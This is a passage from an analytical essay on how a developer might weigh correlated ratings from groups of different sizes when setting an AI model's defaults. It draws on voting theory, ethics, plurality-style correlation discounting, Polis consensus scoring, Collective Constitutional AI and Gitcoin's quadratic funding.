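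Kurz and colleagues extend the analysis to choices along a range, such as how strong a sign of danger has to be before the assistant alerts anyone. In their model, each delegate takes the position of the group's median member, and the assembly adopts the weighted median of the delegates' positions. Like Penrose, they aim to give each person equal influence. A person's chance of being the median member is 1 in 900 in the large community and 1 in 100 in the small one, so the larger community's delegate should be decisive nine times as often. If preferences are independent, large groups have medians closer to the political centre, which already makes that delegate about three times as likely to hold the middle position. The delegate therefore needs only three times the smaller community's weight to be decisive nine times as often. If members of a group share even a small common leaning, this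 advantage nearly vanishes and the delegate needs nine times the weight. These results hold approximately when there are many groups. With only two, any difference in weight lets the larger group decide everything, and Kurz and colleagues think it very debatable whether that or equal weights would be fairer.

### The same correlation, opposite weights

The evidence reading and the two-tier results both start from correlation within groups but move the weights in opposite directions. The table shows the large community's weight relative to the small one's.

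| What the developer weights | Independent | Correlation 0.1 | Wholly shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence: each group's average rating | 9 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Interests: each delegate's yes or no | 3 to 1 | 8.7 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Interests: each group's average stake | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |

In the first row, people's errors are correlated, and the developer is combining two estimates of the same quantity, how good the default is. The developer weights each group's average in proportion to that group's effective number.

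In the second row, the correlation is between people's stakes, and the developer is weighting votes. A delegate votes yes whether the group divided 462 to 438 or 900 to none, so the weight has to stand in for the missing margin. The middle figure assumes that stakes are normally distributed and average zero over many decisions, which makes a delegate's weight proportional to *n*/√*m*, where *m* is the group's effective number. The evidence weight is proportional to *m* itself. For a group of a given size, a lower effective number therefore reduces the group's weight as a source of evidence and raises its delegate's weight.

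The third row is the ordinary sum of stakes. An average stake already shows how much the typical member gains or loses, so the weight only has to supply the number of members. This row applies to a developer with 1,000 individual ratings. Such a developer doesn't need delegates, so no margin is missing.

### Total benefit or equal benefit

Not everyone who counts interests wants the largest total. In *Welfarist evaluations of decision rules for boards of representatives* (2007), Claus Beisbart and Luc Bovens examined two aims for an assembly of delegates. The utilitarian aim is the highest total benefit, and the egalitarian aim is for everyone to benefit equally over many decisions. If interests within groups are uncorrelated, weights proportional to the square root of group size do best on both. If interests within groups are perfectly correlated, the utilitarian aim requires weights proportional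 to group size, while the egalitarian aim requires equal weights for all groups.

The two aims coincide under independence because members of larger groups agree with their delegates less often. When interests are independent, a person in a group of 900 agrees with her delegate only 51.3% of the time, against 54.0% in a group of 100. Giving the larger group's delegate extra weight compensates for this. If everyone in a group has the same interest, each member always agrees with her delegate, so extra weight simply gives members of the larger group an advantage.

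Suppose there are three communities, of 900, 100 and 100 people. The members of each community share a single interest, which is equally likely to favour or oppose a proposal, whatever the other communities want. If votes are weighted by population, the community of 900 always gets its way and the other two get theirs half the time, so an average of 1,000 of the 1,100 people are satisfied. If each community has one vote, each gets its way three-quarters of the time, and an average of 825 people are satisfied. A utilitarian prefers weighting by population, while an egalitarian prefers one vote per community.

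Barberà and Jackson acknowledge that their weights can treat people very unequally. In one set of cases, two countries have one inhabitant each, a third grows from five inhabitants to seven, and everyone's interests are independent. When the third country has five inhabitants, the best rule is one vote per country, and people in the small countries do better than people in the large one. Once it has seven, the best rule lets its delegate decide everything, and people in the small countries can expect no benefit from the vote.

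The egalitarian weights are 1 to 1 when each group's members have identical interests, and so are the evidence weights when each group's members share all their errors. A developer could therefore use equal weights without deciding which argument it accepts. An egalitarian uses them because she thinks someone born into the small community should get her way as often as someone born into the large one, not because she thinks the 900 are repeating one another.

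### A minority that always loses

The egalitarian aim addresses an old complaint about majority rule. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, Abizadeh argues that the majoritarian view of democracy conflicts with political equality because it leaves out the power of numbers, and so cannot account for the inequality that persistent minorities face. Each of the 100 has as many votes as each of the 900, but if the 900 always want the same thing, the 100 get what they want only when the 900 want it too.

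Suppose the developer has to settle ten defaults and the ratings are the same each time. If it adds up the stakes and accepts all ten, each of the 900 people in the large community gains 6, each of the 100 in the small one loses 7, and the total is +4,700. If it rejects one of the ten, the 900 gain 5.4 each, the 100 lose 6.3 each, and the total is 470 lower. Rejecting one looks like a waste to a utilitarian, unless losing every time does further harm that the ratings leave out, such as convincing the 100 that the assistant was built for other people.

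Correlation matters to this complaint because the same people always want the same things, so the losses fall repeatedly on the same 100. If people's interests varied independently from one default to the next, nearly everyone would gain from some defaults and lose from others. This pattern is a good reason for a developer to find out whose interests go together. It is a weaker reason to count any member of the 900 as less than one person, because the developer can instead let the small community prevail on the defaults that matter most to it, or give its members a different setting.

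### Weighting by stake

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that power in any decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. A person's stake is how much the available options differ in their effect on that person's interests, understood as human flourishing. Strong feelings about an issue don't entitle anyone to a larger vote. Equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey think they are in general elections. But when stakes differ, equal votes let many people with little to lose impose a great loss on a few.

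The principle also determines who takes part. Everyone with a stake should have some power, and people without one should have none. The retired nurse has no stake in the family-alert default, so she would have no say in it, though on the evidence reading she might be the most useful person the developer could ask.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that equal respect, which is often used to justify equal votes, better supports votes in proportion to stakes, because equal votes let small stakes override large ones. They also appeal to autonomy. If people had equal power over every decision, including where each of them lives, everyone would be under everyone else's control. A decision that affects one person or region should belong to that person or region. For the assistant, this suggests letting each user turn alerts on or off. Most of the 100 would then lose much less from a default they dislike.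 The exceptions are people who never open the settings and people whose relatives would notice the change. Turning alerts off also affects relatives, such as the man who wants to hear about his sister.

A short theorem connects this principle with the sum of stakes. If each person votes for whichever of two options is better for her, and her vote is weighted by how much the choice affects her interests, the weighted majority always favours the option with the larger total. This is because the difference between the weighted votes on each side equals the difference between the two options' totals. With the family-alert ratings as stakes, the vote is 540 to 70.

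Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove this for a sum that gives more weight to people who are worse off. They apply a concave function (one that rises ever more slowly, such as the square root) to each person's well-being before adding. With the square root, a person who falls from 4 to 1 loses 1 unit (from 2 to 1), and a person who rises from 16 to 19 gains about 0.36, so the loss outweighs the same gain to two such people but not to three. This gives some protection to a minority that has already lost often. But the function applies to each person separately, so how alike people are still makes no difference. And if the two communities have equal stakes and starting points, stake-weighted voting lets the larger one win every time.

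How to measure stakes for this purpose is still disputed. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby also want to weight votes, but they argue that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's criterion faces serious objections and defend one based on personal autonomy instead.

### Doubts about adding up persons

Some philosophers deny that it makes moral sense to add one person's losses to another's. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek imagined a supply of medicine that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. He would toss a coin to give all six the same chance of survival, since each person stands to lose one life and nobody stands to lose five.

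T. M. Scanlon's position in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) is less extreme. He holds that an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject, and that each person can object only on her own behalf. In his best-known example, a man is receiving painful electric shocks in a television station's transmitter room, and stopping them would interrupt a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks we should stop the shocks however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint as serious as the man's. When the harms are equally serious, though, he thinks we should protect the greater number, since otherwise it would make no difference to what we ought to do if one more person were in danger.

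On Scanlon's view, the developer should look for the most serious individual complaint on each side, which the averages of +0.6 and −0.7 don't reveal. Perhaps one of the 100 has a violent relative, and an alert would tell him where she is. If the 900 would lose only some peace of mind without alerts, their number cannot outweigh her complaint. But if some of them would lose a brother whom an alert would have saved, the harms may be close enough for the number of people on each side to matter. The view is hard to apply to a default that creates small risks for many people, because it is unclear whether to compare the risks people face beforehand or the harms a few of them eventually suffer.

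Neither philosopher gives any support to a discount for likeness. Taurek would toss the same coin if the five patients all had different diseases.

People who think that claims add up can also use random choice. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on value alignment, draws on the philosopher John Broome to argue that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and it argues for randomness in algorithmic decisions. If the developer treated 540 and 70 as the strength of the claims on each side, a proportional lottery would give the default an 89% chance of winning. Over many such decisions, the small community would win about one time in nine. A utilitarian would object that each of those wins reduces the total by 470.

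### Alignment as the fair treatment of claims

A developer who accepts the interest reading still has to choose whether to maximize total benefit, benefit everyone equally, weight votes by stake, or give priority to the most serious individual complaint. People disagree about that choice for moral reasons, just as they disagree about the default. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argued that the main task for theorists of alignment is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the true ones.

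Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, develop this into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They criticise two common proposals, that an AI system should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. Both give incomplete guidance when a system deals with several parties. A user in danger may want her assistant to tell nobody while her brother wants it to call him, and an instruction to be helpful and harmless doesn't settle which of them it should help or whose harm matters more. Their deeper criticism is that neither proposal gives enough weight to the need to justify what a system does to the people it affects, in societies where people hold different values.

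Gabriel and Keeling propose that developers should align AI systems with principles that come out of fair processes. If each affected person is owed a justification, then each of the 900 is owed one, even though the same justification would satisfy them all. The 100 are owed one too, and a total of +470 may not be enough to justify the decision to them. They could reasonably ask why the developer added the stakes, why the scale stopped at −1, and whether they will lose the next ten decisions as well.

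Requiring a fair process does not by itself determine the weights used within it. A majority vote, an assembly with one delegate per community and a proportional lottery all have defenders who consider them fair, but they treat the 900 very differently. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest that impartial deliberation could identify principles for alignment. Each participant would then have to consider what people in the other community could accept, which is more than a rating from −1 to +1 requires.

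## The pluralist case for discounting support from within one group

Glen Weyl, Audrey Tang, Vitalik Buterin and several co-authors think a vote should give less weight to support from within one group. Weyl is an economist, Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister, and Buterin co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. They call their outlook plurality and want institutions to reward cooperation across differences. On this view, a family-alert default that people in both communities support has more in its favour than one with as many supporters, all from one community. Most of their work concerns voting and public funding, but researchers have also used a related rule to choose principles for an AI model.

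### From a noisy room to the square root

The argument appears most fully in *⿻ Voting*, a chapter of the book *Plurality* by Weyl, Tang and their collaborators (⿻ is their symbol for plurality). They object that an equal tally ignores differences in how much legitimate interest people have in a decision, and that a majority shows only which way most people lean. They think the will of a group should also include how important issues are to people and how much people know about them. The argument therefore treats votes both as claims of interest, because it counts importance, and as evidence of what is right, because it counts knowledge.

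Weyl's own remedy is quadratic voting. Each person has a budget of credits and can buy several votes on one issue. The number of votes is the square root of the credits spent, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. People buy votes until the next one is worth less to them than saving the credits for another issue, so the total reflects how much they care as well as which side they are on.

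Weyl and Tang compare votes with sounds to explain why a square root is suitable. In a noisy room, a listener can often follow one nearby speaker even though everyone else is louder in total, because the other sounds are unrelated and largely cancel. If 10,000 people each vote +1 or −1 independently and with equal probability, most of their votes cancel too, and the typical size of the total (its standard deviation) is √10,000, or 100. A hundred people who always vote alike also produce a total of +100 or −100. In this sense, 10,000 uncorrelated votes weigh as much as 100 correlated ones.

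Weyl and Tang conclude that a large stakeholder's votes should grow only as the square root of the stake. A shareholder with 10,000 shares and 10,000 votes would far outweigh 10,000 independent people with one share each. With 100 votes, he would affect the total about as much as they do together.

This is correct if influence means a contribution to the variance of the total. A holder with *w* votes adds *w*² to the variance, so twice the votes give four times the influence, and the square root makes influence proportional to stake. But influence can also mean the chance of deciding the outcome. If 10,000 other people vote independently, one vote decides the outcome about 0.8% of the time and a block of ten votes about 8% of the time. Ten times the votes then give about ten times the influence, and a square root leaves large stakeholders with less than their share. Weyl and Tang don't say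 why the first measure is the right one.

### Correlation discounting and eigenvoting

Weyl and Tang warn that these square-root rules are optimal only when each voter is perfectly unified internally and perfectly uncorrelated with the others. Because real voters have social ties, they propose *correlation discounting*, which reduces a vote's weight according to how closely the voter is connected with others. They give no formula, but their reasoning about signals suggests one. If the votes of *n* people have correlation *r* with one another, the typical size of their total is √(*n*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)). To bring that down to √*n*, the typical total for independent voters, each vote needs a weight of

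1 / √(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With a correlation of 0.1, each of the 900 has a weight of about 0.105 and each of the 100 a weight of about 0.303. The table compares the resulting totals with a headcount and with the effective number of informants. It uses 0.1 for both the correlation of votes and the correlation of errors, although the two need not be equal.

| | Large community | Small community | Ratio |
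|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 900 | 100 | 9 to 1 |
| Discount from the signal argument | 94.4 | 30.3 | 3.1 to 1 |
| Effective number | 9.9 | 9.2 | 1.1 to 1 |

The middle row is the geometric mean of the rows above and below it (the square root of 900 × 9.9 is 94.4). The discount is therefore a compromise between counting people and counting informants, and it is wrong for a developer who wants to do only one of them. For the family-alert ratings, the discount gives 94.4 × 0.6 − 30.3 × 0.7, or about +35, so the developer would accept the default, which it would reject using the evidence weights.

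*Eigenvoting* extends the idea to the factors underlying everyone's votes, which a statistician can extract from a table of how the votes correlate. Each factor is a pattern of votes that tend to go together. Here the two main factors would be the shared opinion of the large community and that of the small one. Plurality suggests treating such factors as the "real" independent voters and applying the square-root rule to them. Weyl and Tang call the factors eigenvalues, but strictly speaking they are eigenvectors, and an eigenvalue measures how much variation one factor accounts for.

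If the members of each community always vote alike, the two eigenvalues are 900 and 100, and their square roots give the communities 30 and 10 votes. If the correlation within each community is 0.1, the two main factors have eigenvalues of 90.9 and 10.9 and together account for only about a tenth of the variation among the 1,000 votes. The rest is spread over 998 small factors, and Weyl and Tang don't explain how to treat those. A rule that kept only the main factors would discard most of what people had decided for themselves.

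Eigenvoting is attractive because it is flexible. Some countries already guarantee religious or ethnic groups more power than their numbers would give them. Weyl and Tang object that such arrangements follow old divisions, which may no longer matter, and can entrench them. Eigenvoting calculates its factors from current data, so they would change as alliances changed.

The method also rewards being unlike anyone else. In a discussion of *How Soulbound Tokens Can Make Gitcoin Grants More Pluralistic*, a proposal for a platform that funds public goods, one participant said that a voter's power depends on how unique her profile is. Another warned that too strong a preference for diversity could make the rewarded behaviour indistinguishable from randomness, which would make fake accounts hard to detect. Someone who voted by coin toss would be uncorrelated with everyone else and would escape the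 discount entirely.

### Correlation scores

In *Decentralized Society*, Ohlhaver, Weyl and Buterin (2022) describe how software might measure social connection. People would hold digital tokens that they could not sell, each recording a membership, a credential or some other tie. An online organisation could then give less weight to voters who hold many of the same tokens.

Ohlhaver and colleagues give three reasons for discounting support from within one group. Accounts with the same tokens may all belong to one person, which is a reason to discount them on any view. Even if they belong to different people, those people may have the same bias or be "making the same error in judgment", which is a reason to discount their support as evidence of what is right. Ohlhaver and colleagues later argue that agreement between people with similar affiliations is more likely to indicate a project that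 serves narrower interests, while agreement across affiliations suggests wider benefits.

The argument about narrow interests is strongest when only some of the affected people vote. Support from ten communities may then be a sign that many people who didn't vote would benefit too. But if the developer surveys a representative sample, it can estimate the number of beneficiaries directly. A rule that helps 900 people in one community helps as many people as a rule that helps 90 in each of ten communities.

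One of the proposed correlation scores is the number of groups that two people share, divided by the number that the first of them belongs to. If Abdu belongs to two groups and shares one with Belle, his score with her is 1/2. If Belle belongs only to that group, her score with him is 1. Each person *i* then receives a coefficient α, which the method finds by solving the equations

α*ᵢ* + Σ α*ₖ* *s*(*k*, *i*) = 1,

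where *s*(*k*, *i*) is *k*'s score with *i* and the sum runs over everyone else. People with more ties to other voters generally receive smaller coefficients.

Ohlhaver and colleagues assume the degrees of connection directly in their worked example. Abdu and Belle each count half of the other's benefit as their own, and Abdu and a third person, Shou, each count a quarter of the other's. The coefficients are 4/11 for Abdu, 9/11 for Belle and 10/11 for Shou. Abdu has the least weight because he has ties to both of the others.

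In quadratic voting, a person's credits are multiplied by the coefficient before the square root is taken. If each of the 900 belongs only to the large community and spends one credit, each has a coefficient of 1/900 and casts 1/30 of a vote. Together they cast 30 votes, and by the same calculation the 100 cast 10. These totals are the same as under eigenvoting when the members of each community always vote the same way.

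The assumption about shared benefits gives a different reason for a discount, one that fits the interest reading. If a man votes for what his sister needs and she votes for it too, her stake is counted twice, and giving his vote less weight corrects this. But this discount is for voting on someone else's behalf, and nine hundred people who each want alerts for their own relatives are not counting anyone twice, even if they all attend the same church.

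Ohlhaver and colleagues call their formulas a first attempt. They also propose a score that does not use tokens. It rises when two people fund the same projects, because they assume that such people are acting somewhat more like a single agent. The score cannot distinguish people who copy one another from people who have the same need.

Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023), in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, found that neither this score-based method nor another of the 2022 proposals met their definition of resistance to collusion. They also found that the method with the coefficients can use up a person's contribution without increasing a project's funding. In their view, "good" natural coordination and "bad" planned coordination are mathematically the same, and a mechanism should allow for both. They suggest that a social media platform should consider who likes a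 post as well as how many people do. Knowing who the supporters are is useful to a developer, but it doesn't settle how much anyone's support should count.

A record of memberships that lowers the weight of people's votes could also do harm. Ohlhaver and colleagues acknowledge that the tokens could automate red-lining, in which institutions deny services to members of disfavoured groups. They reply that the tokens would make discrimination more visible than it is now, and so easier to contest. They leave open whether people would want to acquire tokens that reduce their influence. A member of the 900 could increase her weight by leaving the community's organisations or keeping her membership out of the record.

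### Where people stop being the unit

The shareholder with 10,000 votes is one person. Taking the square root of his votes limits his power over other people without ignoring anyone's claim, because he is the only claimant behind those votes. If he were replaced by 10,000 people who had one vote each and always voted alike, the total would still be +10,000 or −10,000. A model of signals would therefore treat the two cases the same way, even though 10,000 people could now gain or lose.

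Weyl and Tang take a rule for one holder of many votes and apply it to many holders who vote alike, which they describe as a natural extension. From that step on, the argument no longer rests on a count of people. Eigenvoting then makes the change explicit by calling the factors the real voters. The signal model correctly predicts the size of the total, but it doesn't include how many people the decision affects.

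Penrose's rule for nations makes the step easier to miss because it already lets one delegate vote for many citizens. But the square root in that rule reflects disagreement among those citizens, so it doesn't support discounting people's votes because they vote alike.

The comparison to a noisy room does not justify the step either. The listener wants to hear the person speaking to him, so it helps him that a coherent voice stands out. A rule that turned down coherent voices would leave him with the background noise. The comparison explains why a united group is powerful, but whether it should be less powerful depends on whether its members are, for example, repeating a rumour or each reporting a different sick relative.

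A pluralist could defend the step by denying that people are separate from their groups. Ohlhaver and colleagues draw on the sociologist Georg Simmel, who held that individuality emerges where social groups intersect. On that view, a factor is part of what makes up many people, so giving it a vote is less strange. But even if a woman's memberships make her who she is, a missed call about her brother is a loss to her and her brother, not to the factor.

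The evidence reading allows units other than people, but it doesn't lead to the square-root rule either. If the members of each community share all their errors, the two communities should be weighted 1 to 1 as evidence. The square-root rule weights them 30 to 10, which no longer counts people equally but still gives the larger community too much weight for a developer looking for evidence.

In the online discussion of *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, Buterin's 2019 proposal for discounting joint support in public funding, someone objected that the scheme would work against a large group of unconnected people who all care about climate change. Another participant replied that whether one person or a million say something should be done makes no difference to the problem of what to do. The key point, this participant wrote, is whether one is using voters "as pain sensors or as decision makers".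 The first use fits the reading of their support as a claim of interest, and the second fits the reading of it as evidence of what is right.

A defender of the proposal conceded in the same discussion that it disadvantages people with genuinely strong preferences more than ordinary quadratic funding does. But the defender argued that close-knit groups already have ways to cooperate, such as social pressure or local taxes, and so need a subsidy less. That may be a good reason for a fund to spend its money elsewhere, but it is harder to apply to an assistant's default, because the 900 cannot use social pressure to make the assistant call anyone.

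### Preventing a permanent majority

Weyl and Tang also give a reason for discounting that doesn't depend on signals. Near the end of the voting chapter of Plurality, they suggest that conflict arises when the same groups are consistently in the majority or the minority. Discounting support from people who are already affiliated should lead new coalitions to form across the old divisions. They don't give evidence for this theory of conflict, but a developer can accept the related moral claim that people should get their way about equally often without accepting the theory.

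That claim is the best way to repair the pluralist argument. It expresses an egalitarian aim about interests, like those Beisbart and Bovens studied for assemblies of delegates, and it does not depend on a second person's support being redundant. Suppose that 100 people always vote alike while 10,000 others vote independently. Each of the 100 is on the winning side about 84% of the time, and each of the others only slightly more than half the time. Each member of the bloc still has only one vote, but she wins more often because 99 other people reliably want what she wants.

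The repair supports a different discount from the one Weyl and Tang derive. A square-root rule would reduce the bloc's total from 100 votes to 10, and its members would still win about 54% of the time. For them to win only as often as everyone else, the rule would have to count all 100 as a single voter. With only two communities, the square root achieves even less. If the 900 always oppose the 100, the vote changes from 900–100 to 30–10, and the 100 still lose every time.

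Social connection is also the wrong thing to measure for this purpose. A woman might belong to all of the large community's organisations but fear her relatives and vote with the 100. A discount based on membership would reduce her vote as much as her neighbours', although she loses as often as anyone in the small community. A developer with the egalitarian aim needs to know who has won and lost past decisions, and how much was at stake for them. If a close-knit group wins no more often than others, this aim gives no reason to discount it.

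The argument about coalitions is more promising. If supporters of the family-alert default need votes from the small community, they have a reason to change the proposal. They might suggest that the assistant contact only a person the user has chosen in advance. That would protect people with dangerous relatives and still give most of the 900 what they want. Support from both communities would then be a sign of a better proposal, which matters on either reading.

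### Group-informed consensus

Polis, an open-source platform for online consultation, puts some of these ideas into practice. Participants vote to agree, disagree or pass on short statements written by other participants. Software places people with similar votes near one another on a two-dimensional map and divides them into clusters. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* describes these clusters as sets of participants who tend to agree with each other. The software forms them from votes alone, regardless of why the votes are similar.

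Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, in *Polis* (2021), defined a score for each statement that later users call *group-informed consensus* or group-aware consensus. It multiplies the shares of each group that agree with the statement. With two groups,

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees).

The software slightly adjusts its estimates of the shares so that a few early votes don't produce extreme values. According to The Computational Democracy Project, even one small group united against a statement can prevent a high score, which is meant to stop a couple of large groups from getting their way.

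Suppose 80% of the 900 and 20% of the 100 support one principle, and 45% of each group support another.

| | First principle | Second principle |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters among the 900 | 720 (80%) | 405 (45%) |
| Supporters among the 100 | 20 (20%) | 45 (45%) |
| Overall support | 74% | 45% |
| Average of the two groups' shares | 50% | 45% |
| Product of the two groups' shares | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The second principle ranks higher, although most people in both communities did not agree with it. Giving the two groups equal weight does not by itself explain this ranking, because the first principle also has the higher average share of agreement across the groups. A developer who treated each community as one informant would still prefer the first principle.

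A penalty for division reverses the order. With two groups, the product equals the square of their average share minus the square of half the difference between their shares. The first principle scores 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16, while the second has nothing subtracted. If support is read as evidence of what is right, disagreement between groups can be a reason for doubt, but it doesn't strengthen the second principle's weak support. The penalty fits better with a concern for the group that would be least satisfied. Even then, if everyone who didn't agree was opposed, both groups would on balance prefer to do without the second principle.

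The rule also gives people unequal influence. One more supporter in the small community raises the first principle's score by 0.008, about 36 times as much as one more supporter in the large community. The difference in community size accounts for a factor of nine, and the difference in level of support accounts for a factor of four.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and CIP applied this rule to an AI model in 2023. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the method and results. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who were representative in age, gender, income and geography and had some familiarity with generative AI. The participants used Polis to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They added 1,127 statements to the 21 examples the researchers had supplied, and cast 38,252 votes.

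The researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275. They removed one statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no way to do so. They would probably have removed a family-alert rule for the same reason.

Polis found two opinion groups. A figure in the paper gives their sizes as 708 and 386, but the total of 1,094 exceeds the reported number of participants. The statements' scores averaged 0.64 and ranged from 0.04 to 0.96. Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in the constitution Anthropic already used, which set the cut-off at 0.723. They then merged similar statements so that an idea would not gain weight merely because several people had submitted it, leaving 75 principles in the public constitution (Anthropic, 2023). This merging discounted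 repetition in the constitution's wording without removing anyone's vote.

Neither principle in the example above would have met that cut-off. A statement needed at least 72.3% support in each group, and about 85% in each if the groups agreed equally. Every statement that passed therefore had a large majority overall, and multiplying the groups' support made a difference only among popular statements. Suppose 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller supported one statement, while 86% of each group supported another. Both would have about 86% support overall, but their scores would be 0.67 and 0.74, so only the second would pass.

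The purpose of the score was to require more than majority support, so an opposing group could keep out a statement that most participants wanted. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) omits this when it describes the process as a kind of majority rule in which the principles chosen by most participants would govern.

Huang and colleagues justify the score as protection against the tyranny of the majority. They also argue that subgroups who feel unrepresented are less likely to reject principles with broad support. Both reasons concern fairness and legitimacy, and neither implies that people who vote alike provide redundant information. The use of this score in AI therefore has more in common with the argument about permanent majorities than with the argument about signals. Huang and colleagues correctly say that every participant had an equal ability to vote, but a vote in the smaller group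 moved that group's share nearly twice as much as a vote in the larger group moved its own.

They trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's existing one, keeping everything else the same. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test and did about equally well in language and mathematics, so a developer can use public input without an obvious loss of quality. The comparison doesn't show whether the group product was a good way to combine that input, because nobody trained a third model on the statements with the highest overall support. The researchers also didn't directly measure how well the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained in this way follows a particular principle.

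High agreement in the consultation made the choice of rule less important. Anthropic later surveyed Americans about AI more generally and again found broad consensus, with little division by party, region or education. Where people disagreed, they differed mostly in how strongly they held their views. A score based on the share of people who agree cannot distinguish a mild preference from a serious fear.

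The limits of the product are clearer when groups seriously disagree. Huang and colleagues mention two conflicting statements that failed because the groups did not reach consensus on them. One would have had the AI put the common good before individual preferences or rights, and the other, individual liberty before collective welfare. A list of principles can leave both out, but the developer of an assistant that can contact a user's family has to choose some default.

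Suppose again that 80% of the 900 and 20% of the 100 want alerts, and that everyone else wants the assistant never to send them. The statement in favour scores 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and the opposite statement scores 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, although 740 people support the first and 260 the second. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address conflicts between principles and left such trade-offs to the model.

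## A discount in use: funding decisions at Gitcoin

The funding platform Gitcoin makes grants to open-source software and other projects that anyone can use. Unlike Anthropic and CIP, it has tried two rules on the same kind of input, one that ignores ties between supporters and one that discounts support from people with ties to each other. Miller, Weyl and Kanich designed the second rule, connection-oriented quadratic funding. Their paper *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) explains the design and reports how the rule fared. *A Case Study in Plural Governance Design* (Miller, Kanich and Weyl, 2024) had already proposed it for public decisions in general, "including decisions about AI alignment".

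### Quadratic funding

Voluntary donations usually give too little to a project that benefits many people, because each donor compares the cost of another dollar with her own benefit alone. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed a subsidy to correct this. If supporters give *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on up to *c*ₙ, the project receives

funding = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)².

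Four gifts of $1 bring a project (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)², or $16. The donors supplied $4, so the subsidy is $12. One person who gave $4 would attract no subsidy, because (√4)² is 4. The subsidy can also be calculated by pairing each donor with every other donor, in both orders, and adding √(*cᵢ* × *cⱼ*) for each pair. Four donors form 12 such pairs, each worth $1. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of donors, so 100 gifts of $1 attract a subsidy of $9,900.

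Under the formula, each donor's gift adds more funding when others also give. When four donors give equal amounts, an extra cent from one adds about four cents to the project. She therefore keeps giving until another dollar of funding is worth only 25 cents to her. At that point, another dollar is worth a dollar to the four combined, so the project has the right amount. This result assumes that donors care only about their own benefit and keep adjusting their gifts in response to one another.

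Gitcoin began using the formula in 2018. Foundations, companies and charities provide a pool of money for each funding round, usually $50,000 to $200,000, and donors choose among projects that the organisers have vetted. Gitcoin then scales the calculated subsidies to add up to the pool, so a larger subsidy for one project means less for the others.

### Pairs of groups instead of pairs of donors

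The modified rule needs a list of social groups and a weight for each person's membership in each group, with each person's weights adding up to 1. For each ordered pair of groups, the rule adds up the gifts from people who belong to the first group but not the second, multiplying each gift by the donor's weight in the first group. It then does the same with the two groups swapped. Finally, it multiplies the two sums and counts the square root of the result toward the project's subsidy.

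Suppose two groups have no members in common, and four people give a project $1 each. The table shows the subsidy before Gitcoin scales it to the pool.

| Where the donors come from | Quadratic funding | Modified rule |
|---|---|---|
| Two from each group | $12 | $4 |
| Three from one, one from the other | $12 | $3.46 |
| All four from one group | $12 | $0 |

In the first row, each group's sum is $2, so each ordering of the two groups adds √(2 × 2), or $2. In the last row, one sum is zero, so the product is zero too. Like the score that Anthropic and CIP used, the rule multiplies support across groups, so a project needs some support from both groups.

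If each person is a group of one, the modified rule is the same as ordinary quadratic funding. If groups have several members but don't overlap, the rule pools each group's gifts as if one donor had made them, then applies quadratic funding. In the first row, the two groups count as two donors of $2 each, which gives (√2 + √2)², or $8, half of which is subsidy.

Miller and colleagues extend the rule to quadratic voting by replacing gifts with voting credits and taking the square root of the resulting funding. If the two communities took opposite sides on the family-alert default and everyone spent one credit, neither side would receive a subsidy, so the communities would cast 30 and 10 votes, as under eigenvoting.

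### Sympathy and double counting

The theoretical case for the modified rule concerns people's interests. Miller and colleagues assume that people donate partly for their own benefit and partly out of sympathy for others. They represent sympathy with a coefficient, an idea that goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth in 1881. If a woman's coefficient towards her neighbour is 1/3, she values a benefit to the neighbour a third as much as the same benefit to herself. To measure the total benefit to society, they add up only what each person gains directly and subtract the cost of the project. They leave out the value people place on others' gains because including it would count the same benefit twice.

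Suppose, for example, that four people live on one street, and that spending *F* dollars on street lighting gives each of them a benefit worth 5 × ln(*F* + 1) dollars. Each extra dollar then helps less than the one before. The right amount to spend is $19, because at that point one more dollar would give each person about 25 cents of benefit, or about a dollar in total. If they care only about themselves, quadratic funding leads them to that amount.

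Now suppose that each also has a coefficient of 1/3 towards each of the other three. Each then donates as if her own benefit were twice as large, and the funding rises to $39. At that level, another dollar brings the four only 50 cents of direct benefit. Theorem 1 of the paper shows more generally that if anyone has some sympathy for another person who benefits, quadratic funding gives the project more than the amount that maximises total benefit.

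When the pool is fixed, the excess comes out of other projects' funding. In an example from Miller and colleagues, one project benefits two people and another benefits only one, but she has many sympathisers who donate for her sake and gain nothing themselves. If she has nine sympathisers and everyone gives $1, the first project has two donors and a calculated subsidy of $2, while the second has ten donors and a calculated subsidy of $90. The second project gets 98% of the pool, although the first helps twice as many people. As the number of sympathisers grows, the second project's share approaches 100%.

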